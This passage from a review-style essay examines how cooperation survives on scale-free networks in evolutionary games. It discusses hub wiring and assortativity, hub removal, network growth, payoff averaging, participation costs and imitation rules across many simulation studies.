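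Li and colleagues found much the same result with ten players between the hubs and some random copying. Cooperation around the defecting hub stayed close to zero, although everyone around the other hub cooperated. The full structured network is a less clear test because all its players are far apart, not only the hubs, so part of the decline may be due to the network's chain-like shape.

### One set of degrees, many outcomes

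Nath, Sinha and Roy covered the widest range of wirings in *Scale-free networks may not necessarily witness cooperation* (2021). They took Barabási–Albert networks of 1,024 players with an average degree of 4 and swapped links to produce S-metrics from 0.3 to 0.99. They simulated the weak prisoner's dilemma with the same procedure as the 2006 study and ran each setting at least 1,000 times.

At every temptation, cooperation was highest when the S-metric, which measures how closely hubs are linked, was between about 0.35 and 0.45. It was poorly maintained when the temptation and the S-metric were both high. All the rewired versions of a network had the same degrees, so degrees alone can't explain these differences.

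Nath and colleagues counted a player as a hub if its degree was more than one standard deviation above the mean. By a rough calculation, that means more than eight or nine links on these networks, which would make about one player in 15 a hub. At T = 1.31, the share of hubs that defected grew with the S-metric until most of them did. The ratio of cooperating to defecting hubs was highest at an S-metric of 0.4, where overall cooperation also peaked. Overall cooperation therefore rises and falls with cooperation among the hubs, and the wiring influences which strategy the hubs adopt.

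They also removed all the defectors from each network and measured assortativity among the remaining cooperators. It was higher at high S-metrics, where there were fewer cooperators, so links between cooperators of similar degree evidently did not prevent the decline in cooperation.

To explain the harm at high S-metrics, Nath and colleagues used a small network of ten players and 13 links. It has two linked hubs with five links each. One hub defects, everyone else cooperates, and T is 1.01. The defecting hub earns 5 × 1.01 = 5.05. The cooperating hub earns 4, because its fifth neighbour is the defector. If it compares itself with the defecting hub, it switches with probability

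(5.05 − 4)/(5 × 1.01) ≈ 0.207.

They conclude that defection is likely to dominate. In a second network, with the same number of players and links but no link between the hubs, the cooperating hub never switches to defection.

The cooperating hub is less likely to switch than the figure of 0.207 suggests, because it picks the defecting hub for comparison only once in five generations on average. Its chance of switching is therefore about 4% per generation. The defecting hub's other neighbours are more likely to switch. If each has two links, one of them to another small cooperator, it picks the hub half the time and then copies it with probability (5.05 − 1)/5.05, so its chance of switching is about 40% per generation. There is roughly a 5% chance that the cooperating hub switches before two of these neighbours defect. Once two have defected, the defecting hub earns only 3.03, less than the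 cooperating hub's 4, and becomes the one likely to switch.

The example therefore shows that a link between hubs can spread defection, but not that it usually does. The same link can spread cooperation if the cooperating hub earns more when the two hubs compare incomes. This removes much of the apparent conflict with the 2005 and 2006 results. Without links between hubs, cooperating hubs cannot convert defecting ones. With a few links, a defecting hub usually loses its cooperating neighbours before it can convert another hub. With many links, a cooperating hub can compare itself with several defecting hubs in the first generations, before any of them has lost its income.

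Simulations by Perc and colleagues support the idea that a few such links are best. Everyone on their square lattice played the weak prisoner's dilemma with four neighbours, so nobody could earn more by having more links. A random minority of influential players were 100 times as likely as others to pass on their strategy given the same payoffs. With probability p, an influential player tried to convert a distant influential player instead of a neighbour. These distant contacts affected copying but not payoffs.

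When 30% of players were influential and p was zero, cooperators died out at b = 1.3. With p at about 0.05, they survived up to b = 2. When 12% were influential and b was 2, the best value of p was about 0.03. If p was lower, an influential cooperator could die out by chance before converting another influential player. If p was higher, the population began to behave as if everyone met everyone, which favours defectors.

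Perc and colleagues also followed the process over time. Influential defectors ran out of neighbours to exploit and then lost to influential cooperators. The hub account predicts the same sequence for hubs, but here every player had the same number of neighbours. The process worked only when influential players were rare enough that they mostly did not share neighbours, which meant below about 14% of the population.

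### The ends of the scale

Nath and colleagues do not report the S-metric of the ordinary Barabási–Albert networks they started with, but *The configuration model for Barabasi-Albert networks* reports a related measure, assortativity. It found that rewiring can make assortativity about three times as negative as it ordinarily is, reaching −0.32 in one network of 2,500 players, so the ordinary value is around −0.1. For 1,024 players with an average degree of 4, a rough calculation from the expected degrees gives an S-metric of about 0.45, though this varies with the size of the largest hub.

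If that estimate is right, an ordinary Barabási–Albert network is already close to the wiring that best supports cooperation, and the early studies drew conclusions about scale-free networks in general from an unusually favourable example. Randomising the network would raise its S-metric to somewhat above 0.5, where Nath and colleagues found less cooperation. This fits the drop in cooperation in the earlier comparisons.

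At the upper end of the scale, the swaps change much more of the network than the links between hubs, and may even split it. *Generation of scale-free assortative networks via Newman rewiring for simulation of diffusion* (2023) reports that assortative rewiring often breaks scale-free networks into many pieces, especially if some nodes have only one link. Nath and colleagues don't describe any step to keep their networks connected. Most of their players have at least two links, which reduces the risk but does not remove it.

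In the extreme case, players with two links would be linked only to each other, in closed rings. A ring with even one defector ends up with only defectors for any b above 1, because defectors in it never switch and the cooperators next to them eventually do. Half of the population could then defect whatever the hubs did. A network with an S-metric of 0.99 may not be sorted this completely, because the measure depends mainly on the hubs, but even there, most players with few links would no longer have a hub to copy.

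*Impact of network assortativity on epidemic and vaccination behaviour* (2020) describes how assortative rewiring of Barabási–Albert networks links the hubs into a more cohesive group that depends less on players with few links. *Mixing patterns in networks* also describes assortative networks as dominated by a core of interconnected hubs.

This removes the advantage that unequal degrees give cooperators. In a core where all nodes have similar degrees, defectors have the same advantage as on a ring or a lattice. At these S-metrics, hubs may therefore defect because their neighbours have similar degrees to their own, even if no single link between hubs does much harm.

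Brask and Brask (2019), in *Connected cooperators and Trojan horses*, rewired networks of 1,000 players with an average degree of 10 to make them more assortative, using only networks that stayed in one piece. Players of similar degree formed groups joined by relatively narrow bridges. These bridges could stop defection from spreading if the best-connected half of the players started as cooperators.

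The effect was largest on networks whose degrees differed only mildly before the rewiring. When all the best-connected players started as cooperators, final cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma approached 40%. When well-connected players were only more likely to start as cooperators, the benefit disappeared, because some defectors started inside the cooperating groups. On assortative scale-free networks, both starts helped in the prisoner's dilemma, but making all the best-connected players cooperators helped more. A dense group of well-connected players can thus preserve cooperation if it contains no defectors, but if it contains some, its many links help defection spread.

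Nath and colleagues also conclude that cooperation may not depend on clustering when degrees stay the same. They point out that earlier studies of clustering kept the overall degree distribution but probably not each player's degree. They swapped links to change the S-metric, not to create triangles, so their own networks are a weak test of this conclusion. By a rough calculation, a randomly wired network with the same degrees would have a clustering coefficient of only 0.01 to 0.02.

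They also counted the players who belonged to no triangle and found that the number of cooperators in this group peaked at the same value of the S-metric as cooperation in the whole network. This group largely determined the overall result, which suggests that most players belonged to no triangle. Assenza and colleagues, by contrast, raised the clustering coefficient from 0 to 0.65. If most players have no triangles, a study can show that cooperation varies for other reasons, but not that adding many triangles would have little effect.

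Clustering does not vary independently of assortativity in these networks either. Xulvi-Brunet and Sokolov found that it increased sharply as they made a Barabási–Albert network more assortative. The triangles around cooperating hubs may therefore not have contributed to the low cooperation that Nath and colleagues found at high S-metrics. A fair test would add triangles while holding the degrees and the S-metric fixed.

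## Whether cooperators must occupy the hubs

On scale-free networks, cooperation and cooperating hubs usually occur together. Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues found the hubs inside the core of permanent cooperators, and *Scale-free networks may not necessarily witness cooperation* reports that most hubs defect at a high S-metric, where cooperation is poor. This pattern fits both the claim that cooperating hubs are sufficient for cooperation to spread and the claim that they are necessary for it, and either claim could be true without the other.

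On a star, where one hub is linked to every other player, a cooperating hub is necessary for cooperation to survive but not sufficient by itself. Floría, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2008) worked out the exact conditions for proportional imitation in *Social Network Reciprocity as a Phase Transition in Evolutionary Cooperation*. If the hub defects, it always earns more than any cooperating leaf, so everyone ends up defecting, even if the leaves are also linked to one another. If the hub cooperates, it needs enough cooperating leaves to earn more than a defecting leaf does. In the weak prisoner's dilemma with b below 2, two are enough, however large the star is. If b is 1.5 and an exploited cooperator loses 0.5, a hub with 100 leaves needs 35 of them to cooperate.

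Most networks have many hubs, none of them linked to everyone, and researchers have had to test the two claims by simulation.

### Choosing who starts on the hubs

In *Influence of initial distributions on robust cooperation in evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma*, Chen, Fu and Wang ranked the players on Barabási–Albert networks by degree. They assigned defection to a chosen share of players at either the top or bottom of the ranking, and compared this with placing the same number of defectors at random. The networks had 3,000 players and an average degree of 4. Players accumulated payoffs in the weak prisoner's dilemma and used the Fermi rule with low noise.

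When cooperators started on the highest-degree nodes, even a small number of them led to high cooperation at almost any b up to 2. When defectors started there, cooperation dropped quickly and recovered only at low b, and not always. If these defectors made up more than half of the population, cooperators died out at every b.

This is good evidence that cooperating hubs are sufficient in the weak game. It does not extend to every game and network, since in *Metric clusters in evolutionary games on scale-free networks*, initially placing cooperators preferentially at the hubs failed to sustain cooperation when payoffs were harsher and degrees were less unequal.

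The evidence that cooperating hubs are necessary is weaker. When the best-connected half of players are made to defect, almost all the remaining cooperators have two links. Players with two links are never neighbours on these networks, so nearly every cooperator has only defecting neighbours and earns nothing. Cooperators in that position would die out on any network, even one without hubs. Chen and colleagues also let the hubs change strategy after the start, so the recoveries at low b don't show that cooperation can survive while the hubs defect.

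### Removing the hubs

Perc (2009), in *Evolution of cooperation on scale-free networks subject to error and attack*, deleted players from Barabási–Albert networks of 5,000 with an average degree of 4. Deleting up to 6% of players at random made no visible difference to cooperation, but at b = 2, deleting the 150 best-connected players (3%) turned 87% of the cooperators into defectors. Deleting the best-connected players reduced cooperation less at low b, and almost not at all in the snowdrift game when the cost of cooperating was low relative to the benefit.

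Perc attributes the decline to the loss of degree heterogeneity, but deleting hubs also deletes their links. By a rough calculation, the top 3% of players hold about a fifth of all link-ends, so deleting them removes about a third of the links and lowers the average degree to below 3. Perc also estimates that the network breaks into separate pieces once about 2.8% of players are deleted, close to where the damage at b = 2 levels off.

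Ichinose, Tenguishi and Tanizawa (2013), in *Robustness of cooperation on scale-free networks under continuous topological change*, avoided this shrinkage. After every generation they deleted one player, added a new one with a random strategy, and restored the number of links. Cooperation still fell sharply, even at low b, when they always deleted the player with the most links. It held up much better when they deleted players at random and gave new links preferentially to well-connected players. This procedure and one that targeted hubs both made the network disassortative, but their effects on cooperation were very different, so the presence of large hubs mattered more here than whom the hubs were linked to.

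Losing hubs therefore harms cooperation in itself, at least when temptation is high. However, the targeted deletions continued for thousands of generations and left a network with no hubs. Neither study shows that cooperating hubs are necessary, because a deleted hub neither cooperates nor defects. A direct test would leave the hubs and their links in place and force the hubs to defect.

Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and Moreno (2011), in *Cooperation in scale-free networks with limited associative capacities*, kept the hubs but limited how many games they played. In each round, every player picked a limited number of neighbours to play with and also played with any neighbour who picked it. In the weak prisoner's dilemma, cooperation rose with the limit but levelled off well before the limit reached the largest degree. When cooperating had a cost, a moderate limit sometimes produced more cooperation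 than no limit.

The limit restricts hubs less than it seems to. According to Poncela and colleagues' formula, a hub with 100 links still plays about 96 games per round under a limit of 20, because most of its neighbours have few links and pick it every time. Two such hubs linked to each other would meet in only 36% of rounds. The study therefore shows mainly that hubs don't need to meet in every round, and it leaves open whether they need to cooperate.

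### Networks that grow during the game

All these networks were fully built before the first game. In *Complex cooperative networks from evolutionary preferential attachment*, Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2008) let the network grow while its members played the weak prisoner's dilemma. They started with three linked cooperators and added players one at a time, each with two links and equally likely to cooperate or defect. After every ten arrivals, everyone played a round and could copy a neighbour by proportional imitation. The network stopped growing at 1,000 players.

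Newcomers preferred to link to players who had earned more. A player's chance of gaining a new link was proportional to 1 − ε + ε × payoff, where ε is between 0 and 1 and the payoff is the player's total from the last round. At ε = 0.99, a player who had earned 10 was about 990 times as likely to gain a link as one who had earned nothing. The networks had only mild differences in degree when ε was near 0, but they were scale-free and cooperation was at its highest when ε was near 1.

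Yet the hubs were often defectors, more so as b rose, and most cooperators had intermediate degrees. A defecting hub on a fixed network loses its high payoff as its neighbours copy it, but on a growing network it keeps gaining new neighbours. Half of these start as cooperators, and the hub exploits each one until it switches to defection. The hub's high payoff then attracts more newcomers. Players with intermediate degrees rarely gain a new neighbour, so the game around them proceeds much as it would on a fixed network, and cooperation can become established.

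Cooperation can therefore be high while the network is growing, even if many of the largest hubs defect. When growth stopped, however, the usual pattern began to return. For b below about 2.5, cooperation rose further as cooperators took over high-degree players. Above that value, the few cooperators failed to take over the hubs and died out.

In *Evolutionary game dynamics in a growing structured population*, Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2009) got a different result with the donation game and the Fermi rule, which sometimes lets players copy a neighbour who earned less. Cooperation was high while the network grew but fell afterwards. Even a moderate preference for linking to successful players produced super-hubs, which were linked to much of the network. When the researchers gave everyone on a finished network a new random strategy, cooperation did not recover to any significant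 level within 10,000 rounds.

Very large hubs are thus not sufficient for cooperation. It is less clear whether *cooperating* hubs would have been sufficient, because the reset also randomised the hubs' strategies. Poncela and colleagues report that the outcome depended on how many cooperators initially surrounded the super-hubs, much as it does on a star graph.

The founders' strategies matter too, since the oldest players tend to become hubs. Miller and Knowles (2015), in *Population Fluctuation Promotes Cooperation in Networks*, found that cooperation depended less on the founders if the population repeatedly grew and was cut back. Cooperation could then emerge even from a random network of defectors.

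### Hubs that go on defecting

A follow-up examined how long defecting hubs last once growth ends. In *Cooperative scale-free networks despite the presence of defector hubs*, Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2009) grew networks of 4,000 players with an average degree of 4 and ε = 0.99, froze them, and ran the game for another 10 million steps. At b = 2.2, cooperators took over almost all the players with few links, who make up most of the population, and most of this happened within 10,000 steps. Some hubs were still defecting at the end. This was very rare at low b but became rapidly more common as b rose. (Many definitions of the prisoner's dilemma exclude values of b above 2.)

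The high cooperation comes mostly from how the nodes are linked. Cooperation stayed high when Poncela and colleagues shuffled the strategies, but it fell below even the level on Barabási–Albert networks when they shuffled the links without changing any node's degree. A network grown at b = 2.1 also supported far more cooperation than a Barabási–Albert network when they held both networks fixed.

These networks are disassortative, so a defecting hub may have no link to a cooperating one. Floría and colleagues had already proved that two unlinked hubs can keep opposite strategies forever. In their model, the hubs share some neighbours, and the cooperating hub also has neighbours of its own, who all cooperate.

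The defecting hub never switches, because it always earns more than any cooperator it could copy. A shared neighbour that cooperates earns 1 from the cooperating hub and 1 from each cooperating neighbour within the shared set. The defecting hub earns b from that player and b from each of the same neighbours. In the weak prisoner's dilemma, the cooperating hub is safe if the number of its own neighbours is greater than

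b(k + 1),

where k is the largest number of links that any shared neighbour has within the set. At b = 2.2 and k = 2, seven are enough, however many neighbours the hubs share. If exploited cooperators lose 0.1 and the hubs share 100 neighbours, the cooperating hub needs 17. The shared neighbours switch back and forth indefinitely, like the player between two hubs in the example from Li and colleagues.

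The frozen networks contained similar arrangements. Defecting hubs were connected mainly to cooperators with few links, while cooperating hubs were connected to one another and to many players with few links.

So not every hub has to cooperate. But the proof also shows that without the cooperating hub and its supporters, the defecting hub would be linked to everyone who remained, and all of them would end up defecting. The frozen networks don't show that cooperation can survive when no hub cooperates.

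### Networks whose links keep changing

A hub can also gain new neighbours when the network isn't growing. In *Network Fluctuations Hinder Cooperation in Evolutionary Games*, Antonioni and Tomassini (2011) changed the links of Barabási–Albert networks at random during the game. The networks had 2,000 players and an average degree of about 8, and players accumulated payoffs and used proportional imitation. The table gives the average share of cooperators over the whole prisoner's dilemma region. This includes the harshest payoffs, so the averages are low even for the fixed networks.

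| How links changed | No changes | Slower changes | Faster changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new Barabási–Albert network replaced the old one | 13.1% | 2.5% | 0.9% |
| Pairs of links swapped ends, leaving degrees unchanged | 13.1% | 5.5% | 1.7% |
| Single links moved, mostly to well-connected players | 7.2% | 5.7% | 0.9% |

The swaps are the most informative test, because every hub kept its degree. At the slower rate, they changed about 5% of the links per generation, so a hub with 100 links gained about five new neighbours. A defecting hub could therefore lose some neighbours it had turned into defectors and gain others who might cooperate, which weakens the feedback that would otherwise reduce its payoff. Antonioni and Tomassini attribute the decline mainly to the changing neighbourhoods and partly to the loss of links between the oldest hubs.

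The last row suggests that the first cause matters more at the slower rate. In that row, the network that stayed fixed during the game had already been rewired in the same way beforehand, which left cooperation at 7.2%. Slow changes during the game reduced it only to 5.7%. Cooperation collapsed under fast changes, although these also made degrees less unequal.

Hubs are not sufficient for cooperation if their neighbours change too quickly. The study doesn't report which strategies the hubs adopted, so it cannot show whether cooperation requires cooperators at the hubs.

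Changing links do not always harm cooperation. *Evolution of Cooperation on Temporal Networks* (2016) found more cooperation on changing networks than on fixed ones, except when players had few rounds between changes. Scale-free networks still supported more cooperation than random ones. *Temporal networks provide a unifying understanding of the evolution of cooperation* (2023) reports that changing networks with unequal degrees can help cooperators take over a population. The harm that Antonioni and Tomassini found probably depends on players having little time between changes.

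### Cooperation without hubs

Nowak and May showed with their chessboard model that cooperation can survive without hubs. In *Emergence of Cooperation in Non-scale-free Networks*, Zhang, Aziz-Alaoui and colleagues (2014) found conditions in which networks without large hubs do better than Barabási–Albert networks. They compared four kinds of network, each with 1,024 players and an average degree of about 6. Players added up their payoffs, sometimes over 30 rounds or more, before the totals were reset to zero. In each round, a player adopted whichever strategy had the higher average payoff among itself and its neighbours.

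At b = 1.9, cooperation was close to zero on the Barabási–Albert networks and on networks where everyone had the same degree. It remained fairly high on random networks and on small-world networks, which Zhang and colleagues made by randomly rewiring 10% of the links in a regular network. Both supported more cooperation than Barabási–Albert networks for b between about 1.6 and 2. At b = 1.5, Barabási–Albert networks also supported cooperation well, and under proportional imitation they remained the best of the four.

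Cooperation in general therefore requires neither hubs nor cooperators on them. This is weak evidence on whether hubs must cooperate on a scale-free network, where there was hardly any cooperation at b = 1.9. Zhang and colleagues report that cooperators on the Barabási–Albert networks did not preferentially occupy the hubs. But these populations tended towards full cooperation or full defection, and when everyone cooperates, the proportion of cooperators is the same at every degree, whatever role the hubs played.

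### Paying hubs to cooperate

If cooperation depended only on cooperating hubs, supporting them would be the best way to raise it. In *Exogenous Rewards for Promoting Cooperation in Scale-Free Networks*, Cimpeanu, Han and Santos (2019) simulated an outside body that adds a bonus to selected cooperators' payoffs. They used Barabási–Albert networks and the highly clustered minimal model, both with 5,000 players and an average degree of 4. Players faced the weak prisoner's dilemma at b = 1.8 and copied their highest-earning neighbour.

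One scheme paid cooperators whose degree was above a chosen fraction of the largest degree in the network. It rarely helped on Barabási–Albert networks, because cooperators already occupied the hubs and the remaining defectors were around players with few links, whom the payments did not reach. By a rough calculation, even a threshold of one-tenth of the largest degree would exclude about 97% of players. Cooperating hubs were enough for a high level of cooperation on these networks, but not for full cooperation.

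Another scheme gave a bonus to cooperators who had too few cooperating neighbours. It could bring Barabási–Albert networks to full cooperation if the bonus was large and went to nearly all cooperators who had any defecting neighbours. But it reduced cooperation over a wider range of settings than any other scheme. A bonus that was too small let cooperators survive beside defectors but did not convert the defectors, who went on exploiting them.

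Without payments, the outcome on the clustered networks depended heavily on the oldest and best-connected players. If they started as defectors, defection was likely to spread quickly. But a small bonus to all cooperators was enough to produce full cooperation, even after cooperation had begun to collapse. Payments based on local conditions also worked at most settings. Cooperation can therefore still spread when the hubs start as defectors, if cooperators elsewhere have some support.

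The results of paying by degree on these clustered networks are harder to interpret. Cimpeanu and colleagues report full cooperation with small bonuses at a threshold of about 0.6, but also state that raising the threshold above a minimal level brought no gain unless the bonus was extremely large. They conclude that ignoring players with few links makes payments ineffective on both kinds of network. Combining the two criteria, with a degree threshold of only 0.05, almost eliminated the risk of reducing cooperation on Barabási–Albert networks and still increased cooperation on the clustered ones.

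## How payoffs are counted and strategies copied

A cooperating hub leads its neighbours to cooperate only if it earns more than they do and they copy whoever earns more. Both conditions come from the simulations' rules. Some have therefore argued that the success of cooperation on scale-free networks has more to do with those rules than with the networks.

### Totals and averages

Most of the studies discussed so far use accumulated payoffs. Using average payoffs instead can reverse which node copies which, as the example of the two linked hubs shows. In that example, b is 1.5 and the cooperating hub has eleven neighbours, five of which cooperate. The hub's total payoff is 5 and a defecting leaf's is 1.5, so the leaf may copy the hub. But the hub's average payoff is only 5/11, or about 0.45, while the leaf plays a single game and still averages 1.5, so the hub may copy the leaf when payoffs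 are averaged.

With total payoffs, the hub had a 2.2% chance of switching to defection in the first generation, and it could switch only by copying the other hub. With average payoffs, if the hub picks a defecting leaf, it copies that leaf with probability (1.5 − 0.45)/1.5, or about 70%. Five of its neighbours are defecting leaves, so its chance of switching rises to about 34% per generation.

More cooperating neighbours would not make a cooperating hub safe from a defecting leaf. A cooperator in the weak prisoner's dilemma can average at most 1, while a leaf that exploits the hub always averages b, which is greater than 1. Defectors with two links are less of a threat. When b = 1.5, a defector with one cooperating and one defecting neighbour averages 0.75, which is less than the hub's average if more than three-quarters of the hub's neighbours cooperate.

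Under proportional imitation, total and average payoffs give exactly the same copying probabilities when everyone on the network has the same degree. Any effect of choosing one over the other therefore depends on differences in degree.

Wu, Xu and Wang (2005), in *Does the scale-free topology favor the emergence of cooperation?*, tested average payoffs on Barabási–Albert networks of 10,000 players with an average degree of 4. Under proportional imitation, cooperators almost disappeared when b was above 1.4. With total payoffs and nothing else changed, cooperators again dominated for all values of b up to 2. With average payoffs, cooperation declined in much the same way on a random network where everyone had four neighbours.

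A player's payoff can also lie somewhere between its total and its average. Szolnoki, Perc and Danku (2007), in *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks*, gave a player with total P and degree k the payoff

αP + (1 − α)P/k,

where α = 1 gives totals and α = 0 gives averages. Cooperators dominated at every b between 1 and 2 when α was 1. Their share fell continuously as α was lowered, and at α = 0 they were practically extinct for b above 1.2.

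At b = 1.5, most of the best-connected players still cooperated when α was close to zero, although cooperation among players with few links had already fallen a long way. A large hub needs only a small weight on total payoffs to earn more than a defecting leaf. If a hub has 100 links and half of its neighbours cooperate, α only has to be above 0.02. The hub with eleven links needs an α above 0.23.

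Near α = 0, cooperation was not high even though cooperators held most of the hubs most of the time. Hubs changed strategy far more often than they did with total payoffs, and cooperators kept losing them to defectors. Szolnoki and colleagues see these interruptions as the main reason cooperation failed to spread. The direction of copying reversed only at α = 0, where strategies passed from players with few links to players with many.

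*Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks* describes a harder test, in which everyone starts as a defector and cooperators appear only by mutation. Total payoffs again produced more cooperation than average payoffs, but the gap narrowed as the average degree rose from 4 to 16, partly because cooperation rose under average payoffs. A rare cooperator with more links is more likely to have a cooperating neighbour. In a donation game, cooperation dropped sharply under both methods, and the pattern seen in the weak game held only when the benefit of helping was eleven times its cost.

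### Charging for each game

*Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation* (Masuda, 2007) kept total payoffs but subtracted a participation cost h from each player's payoff in every game. Two cooperators then get 1 − h each, a defector who exploits a cooperator gets T − h, and everyone else gets −h. The cost is the same whatever a player does, so it does not change the dilemma between two players, but a hub incurs it many times because it plays many games.

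A cooperator with k links who has a share x of cooperators among its neighbours now earns

k(x − h).

Extra links raise a cooperating hub's payoff only if x, the fraction of its neighbours that cooperate, is greater than the fee h. With a fee of 0.5, the hub benefits from extra links only if more than half of its neighbours cooperate. The hub with eleven links earns more than a defecting leaf only if the fee is below 0.35.

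Masuda compared Barabási–Albert networks with random networks in which every player had eight neighbours. All the networks had 5,000 players and an average degree of 8. The fee made no difference on the equal-degree networks. On the scale-free networks, strategies began to spread from poorly connected players to hubs when the fee reached about 0.24.

| Fee per game | Values of T at which scale-free networks had more cooperators |
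|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 to 1.4 |
| 0.6 | 1 to 1.1 |
| 1 | None |

At fees above about 2, roughly half of the players on scale-free networks were still cooperating after 5,000 generations, whatever the temptation to defect. This was because strategies changed slowly, and Masuda expects cooperation to fall eventually. Players with few links lost the least, so they had little reason to copy anyone and could keep their starting strategies for more than 300,000 generations.

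These results also show that the weak prisoner's dilemma makes an assumption when it sets the payoff for mutual defection to zero. In a well-mixed population this is only a choice of units, but on a network with unequal degrees it also determines whether having another neighbour is worth anything in itself. *Evolutionary game theory* (2009), a review by Carlos Roca, José Cuesta and Angel Sánchez, notes that adding a constant to every payoff favours well-connected players if the constant is positive and harms them if it is negative. Averaging payoffs over neighbours avoids this problem because the constant shifts everyone's average by the same amount.

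### When well-connected players really earn more

Xie, Shi and Lin (2017), in *Impact of interaction style and degree on the evolution of cooperation*, object that averaging payoffs can leave hubs earning far less than players with few links, whereas well-connected people in real organisations are usually leaders or well-known figures who earn more than others. Averaging also assumes that everyone is equally good at benefiting from an encounter. Xie, Shi and Lin accept that nobody has time for unlimited contacts, but would rather use total payoffs and limit the number of games.

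The right way to count payoffs depends on the setting. Totals suit cases where each contact brings separate income and costs little to keep, such as a wholesaler with many customers, and the early results for hubs apply most directly to these cases. Averages make more sense if people divide a fixed amount of time among their contacts, or if they judge a strategy by what it earns per encounter. Masuda suggests that fees fit environmental problems, political conflicts and some human relationships, where people cannot avoid taking part and even the best available outcome may be bad.

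Limiting the number of games can raise or lower cooperation. In the study by Poncela and colleagues, some moderate limits raised it because a cooperating hub bore the cost of cooperation in fewer games with defectors. The best limit was higher when the cost of cooperation was higher. If the benefit was low enough relative to the cost, having no limit worked best, and a limit of about 10 or less always did worse than no limit.

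Xie and colleagues used a stricter limit, under which a game took place only if both players were still below their maximum for the round. Cooperation in the weak prisoner's dilemma rose with the limit. When nobody could play more than four games per round, cooperation was much lower on Barabási–Albert networks than on a ring where everyone had four neighbours. Losing the extra games therefore removed the hubs' advantage, but the comparison is not quite even, because half of the players on the scale-free network had only two links and could never play four games. Partners on the scale-free network also changed from round to round, while those on the ring stayed the same.

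Whom the hubs played also mattered. With a limit of 16 and b = 1.7, all the well-connected players cooperated when players chose partners at random. When players preferred well-connected partners, the hubs mostly played one another and many of them defected, much as they do on assortative networks.

### Copying the best neighbour

Nowak and May's rule of always copying the highest earner in the neighbourhood is an alternative to proportional imitation. *Imperfect Imitation Can Enhance Cooperation* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2009) compared these two rules and a mixture of them on Barabási–Albert networks and on lattices, both with an average degree of 8. The table gives the share of cooperators, averaged over all the payoffs in each game. Half the players cooperated at the start.

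| Game and network | Proportional imitation | Copying the best | Either rule, with equal chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, scale-free | 13% | 5% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, lattice | 4% | 20% | 22% |
| Snowdrift game, scale-free | 84% | 93% | 99.5% |
| Snowdrift game, lattice | 41% | 61% | 48% |
| Stag hunt, scale-free | 62% | 64% | 81% |
| Stag hunt, lattice | 83% | 95% | 100% |

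In the prisoner's dilemma, scale-free networks support more cooperation than lattices under proportional imitation, but less when players copy the best. In the snowdrift game, scale-free networks support more cooperation under every rule, while in the stag hunt lattices always do.

The pair of linked hubs, one cooperating and one defecting, suggests why copying the best is bad for hubs in the prisoner's dilemma. The defecting hub earns more at the start. Under proportional imitation, it usually loses that lead before the cooperating hub copies it. If the cooperating hub copies the best instead, it switches to defection in the first generation, and soon everyone defects.

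This depends on all players switching simultaneously. If they take turns, some leaves will usually switch strategy before the cooperating hub does. That may help explain why Roca and colleagues found that simultaneous and sequential updating gave very different results on scale-free networks, especially when players nearly always copied their best-scoring neighbour. Santos and colleagues had seen no such sensitivity, but they used proportional imitation.

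The high cooperation under the mixed rule is harder to explain. On a lattice, proportional imitation makes the straight edges of a block of cooperators uneven, and copying the best then lets cooperators advance from the uneven places. Scale-free networks have no such edges, and Roca and colleagues don't separately explain the result on these networks.

According to *Evolutionary game theory*, the benefit of unequal degrees is robust only in the snowdrift game. S is positive there, so a cooperating hub earns something from every neighbour, including the defectors.

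Wu and colleagues also tried several copying rules, all using average payoffs. When players copied the neighbour with the highest average payoff, cooperation was low over a wide range of b. Under the Fermi rule, cooperators died out above a certain b, and more noise lowered that threshold.

### Choosing without copying

An alternative to copying is the best-response rule, under which a player picks whichever strategy would earn it more against its neighbours' current strategies. If a share x of its neighbours cooperate, cooperating earns x + (1 − x)S per game and defecting earns xT. Multiplying both by the number of neighbours gives the total payoffs but does not change which is larger, so a hub and a leaf with the same share of cooperating neighbours make the same choice.

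*Promotion of cooperation on networks?* confirms that hubs lose their importance under this rule. In simulations that started with half the players cooperating, scale-free networks, random networks and lattices gave practically the same results as a well-mixed population. This was inevitable in the prisoner's dilemma, where defection is always the best response, but it also happened in the snowdrift game, where hubs help cooperation most when players copy their neighbours. Unequal degrees therefore help cooperation only if players compare their earnings with those of neighbours who have more or fewer links.

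### Copying people further away

Most models let players copy only their direct neighbours. Inaba and Akiyama (2022), in *Effect of expanding learning scope on the evolution of cooperation*, let players copy others further away in a public goods game on Barabási–Albert networks of 1,000 players with an average degree of 4. Each player hosted a game with three others. The player then looked at three players within a certain number of links, copied the strategy of the highest earner if that player had earned more, and switched to a random strategy 1% of the time.

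| How far away players could copy | Cooperation when the pot was doubled | Cooperation when the pot was tripled |
|---|---|---|
| Direct neighbours | 0.9% | 88.6% |
| Up to two links | – | 28.8% |
| Up to five links | 16.8% | 58.8% |

Cooperation in the favourable case fell by about two-thirds when players could look just one link further. A leaf can then copy a different hub, much as leaves in Peña and Rochat's simulations could copy one another.

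Cooperation recovered when players could copy others much further away in the network, but the hubs were not responsible. When players could copy only their direct neighbours, the best-connected players were slightly more cooperative than the rest. With a range of five links, which covers almost the entire network, players with few links were more cooperative. Inaba and Akiyama conclude that a second mechanism takes over at long range, and that cooperation is lowest at intermediate ranges because neither mechanism works well there.

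Widening the choice of game partners reduced cooperation much more. When players drew their partners from up to two links away but still copied only direct neighbours, cooperation with a tripled pot fell from 88.6% to 0.5%. Defectors could then exploit the groups around cooperating hubs from outside.

### Following the majority

People may also adopt a strategy because it is common around them. *Conformity Hinders the Evolution of Cooperation on Scale-Free Networks* (2009) reports that some conformity strengthened cooperation on rings, but could strongly hinder it on scale-free networks unless cooperators started in the majority.

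*Public Goods Game on Complex Networks* (Manfredi, Vicario and colleagues, July 2026) reports a more detailed test with 1,000 players. Each player picks a random neighbour and copies its strategy with a probability that has two parts. The first is proportional to how much more the neighbour earned than the player, and is zero if the neighbour earned less. The second is the share of the player's neighbourhood, including the player, that already uses the neighbour's strategy. Each player has its own fixed weights for the two parts.

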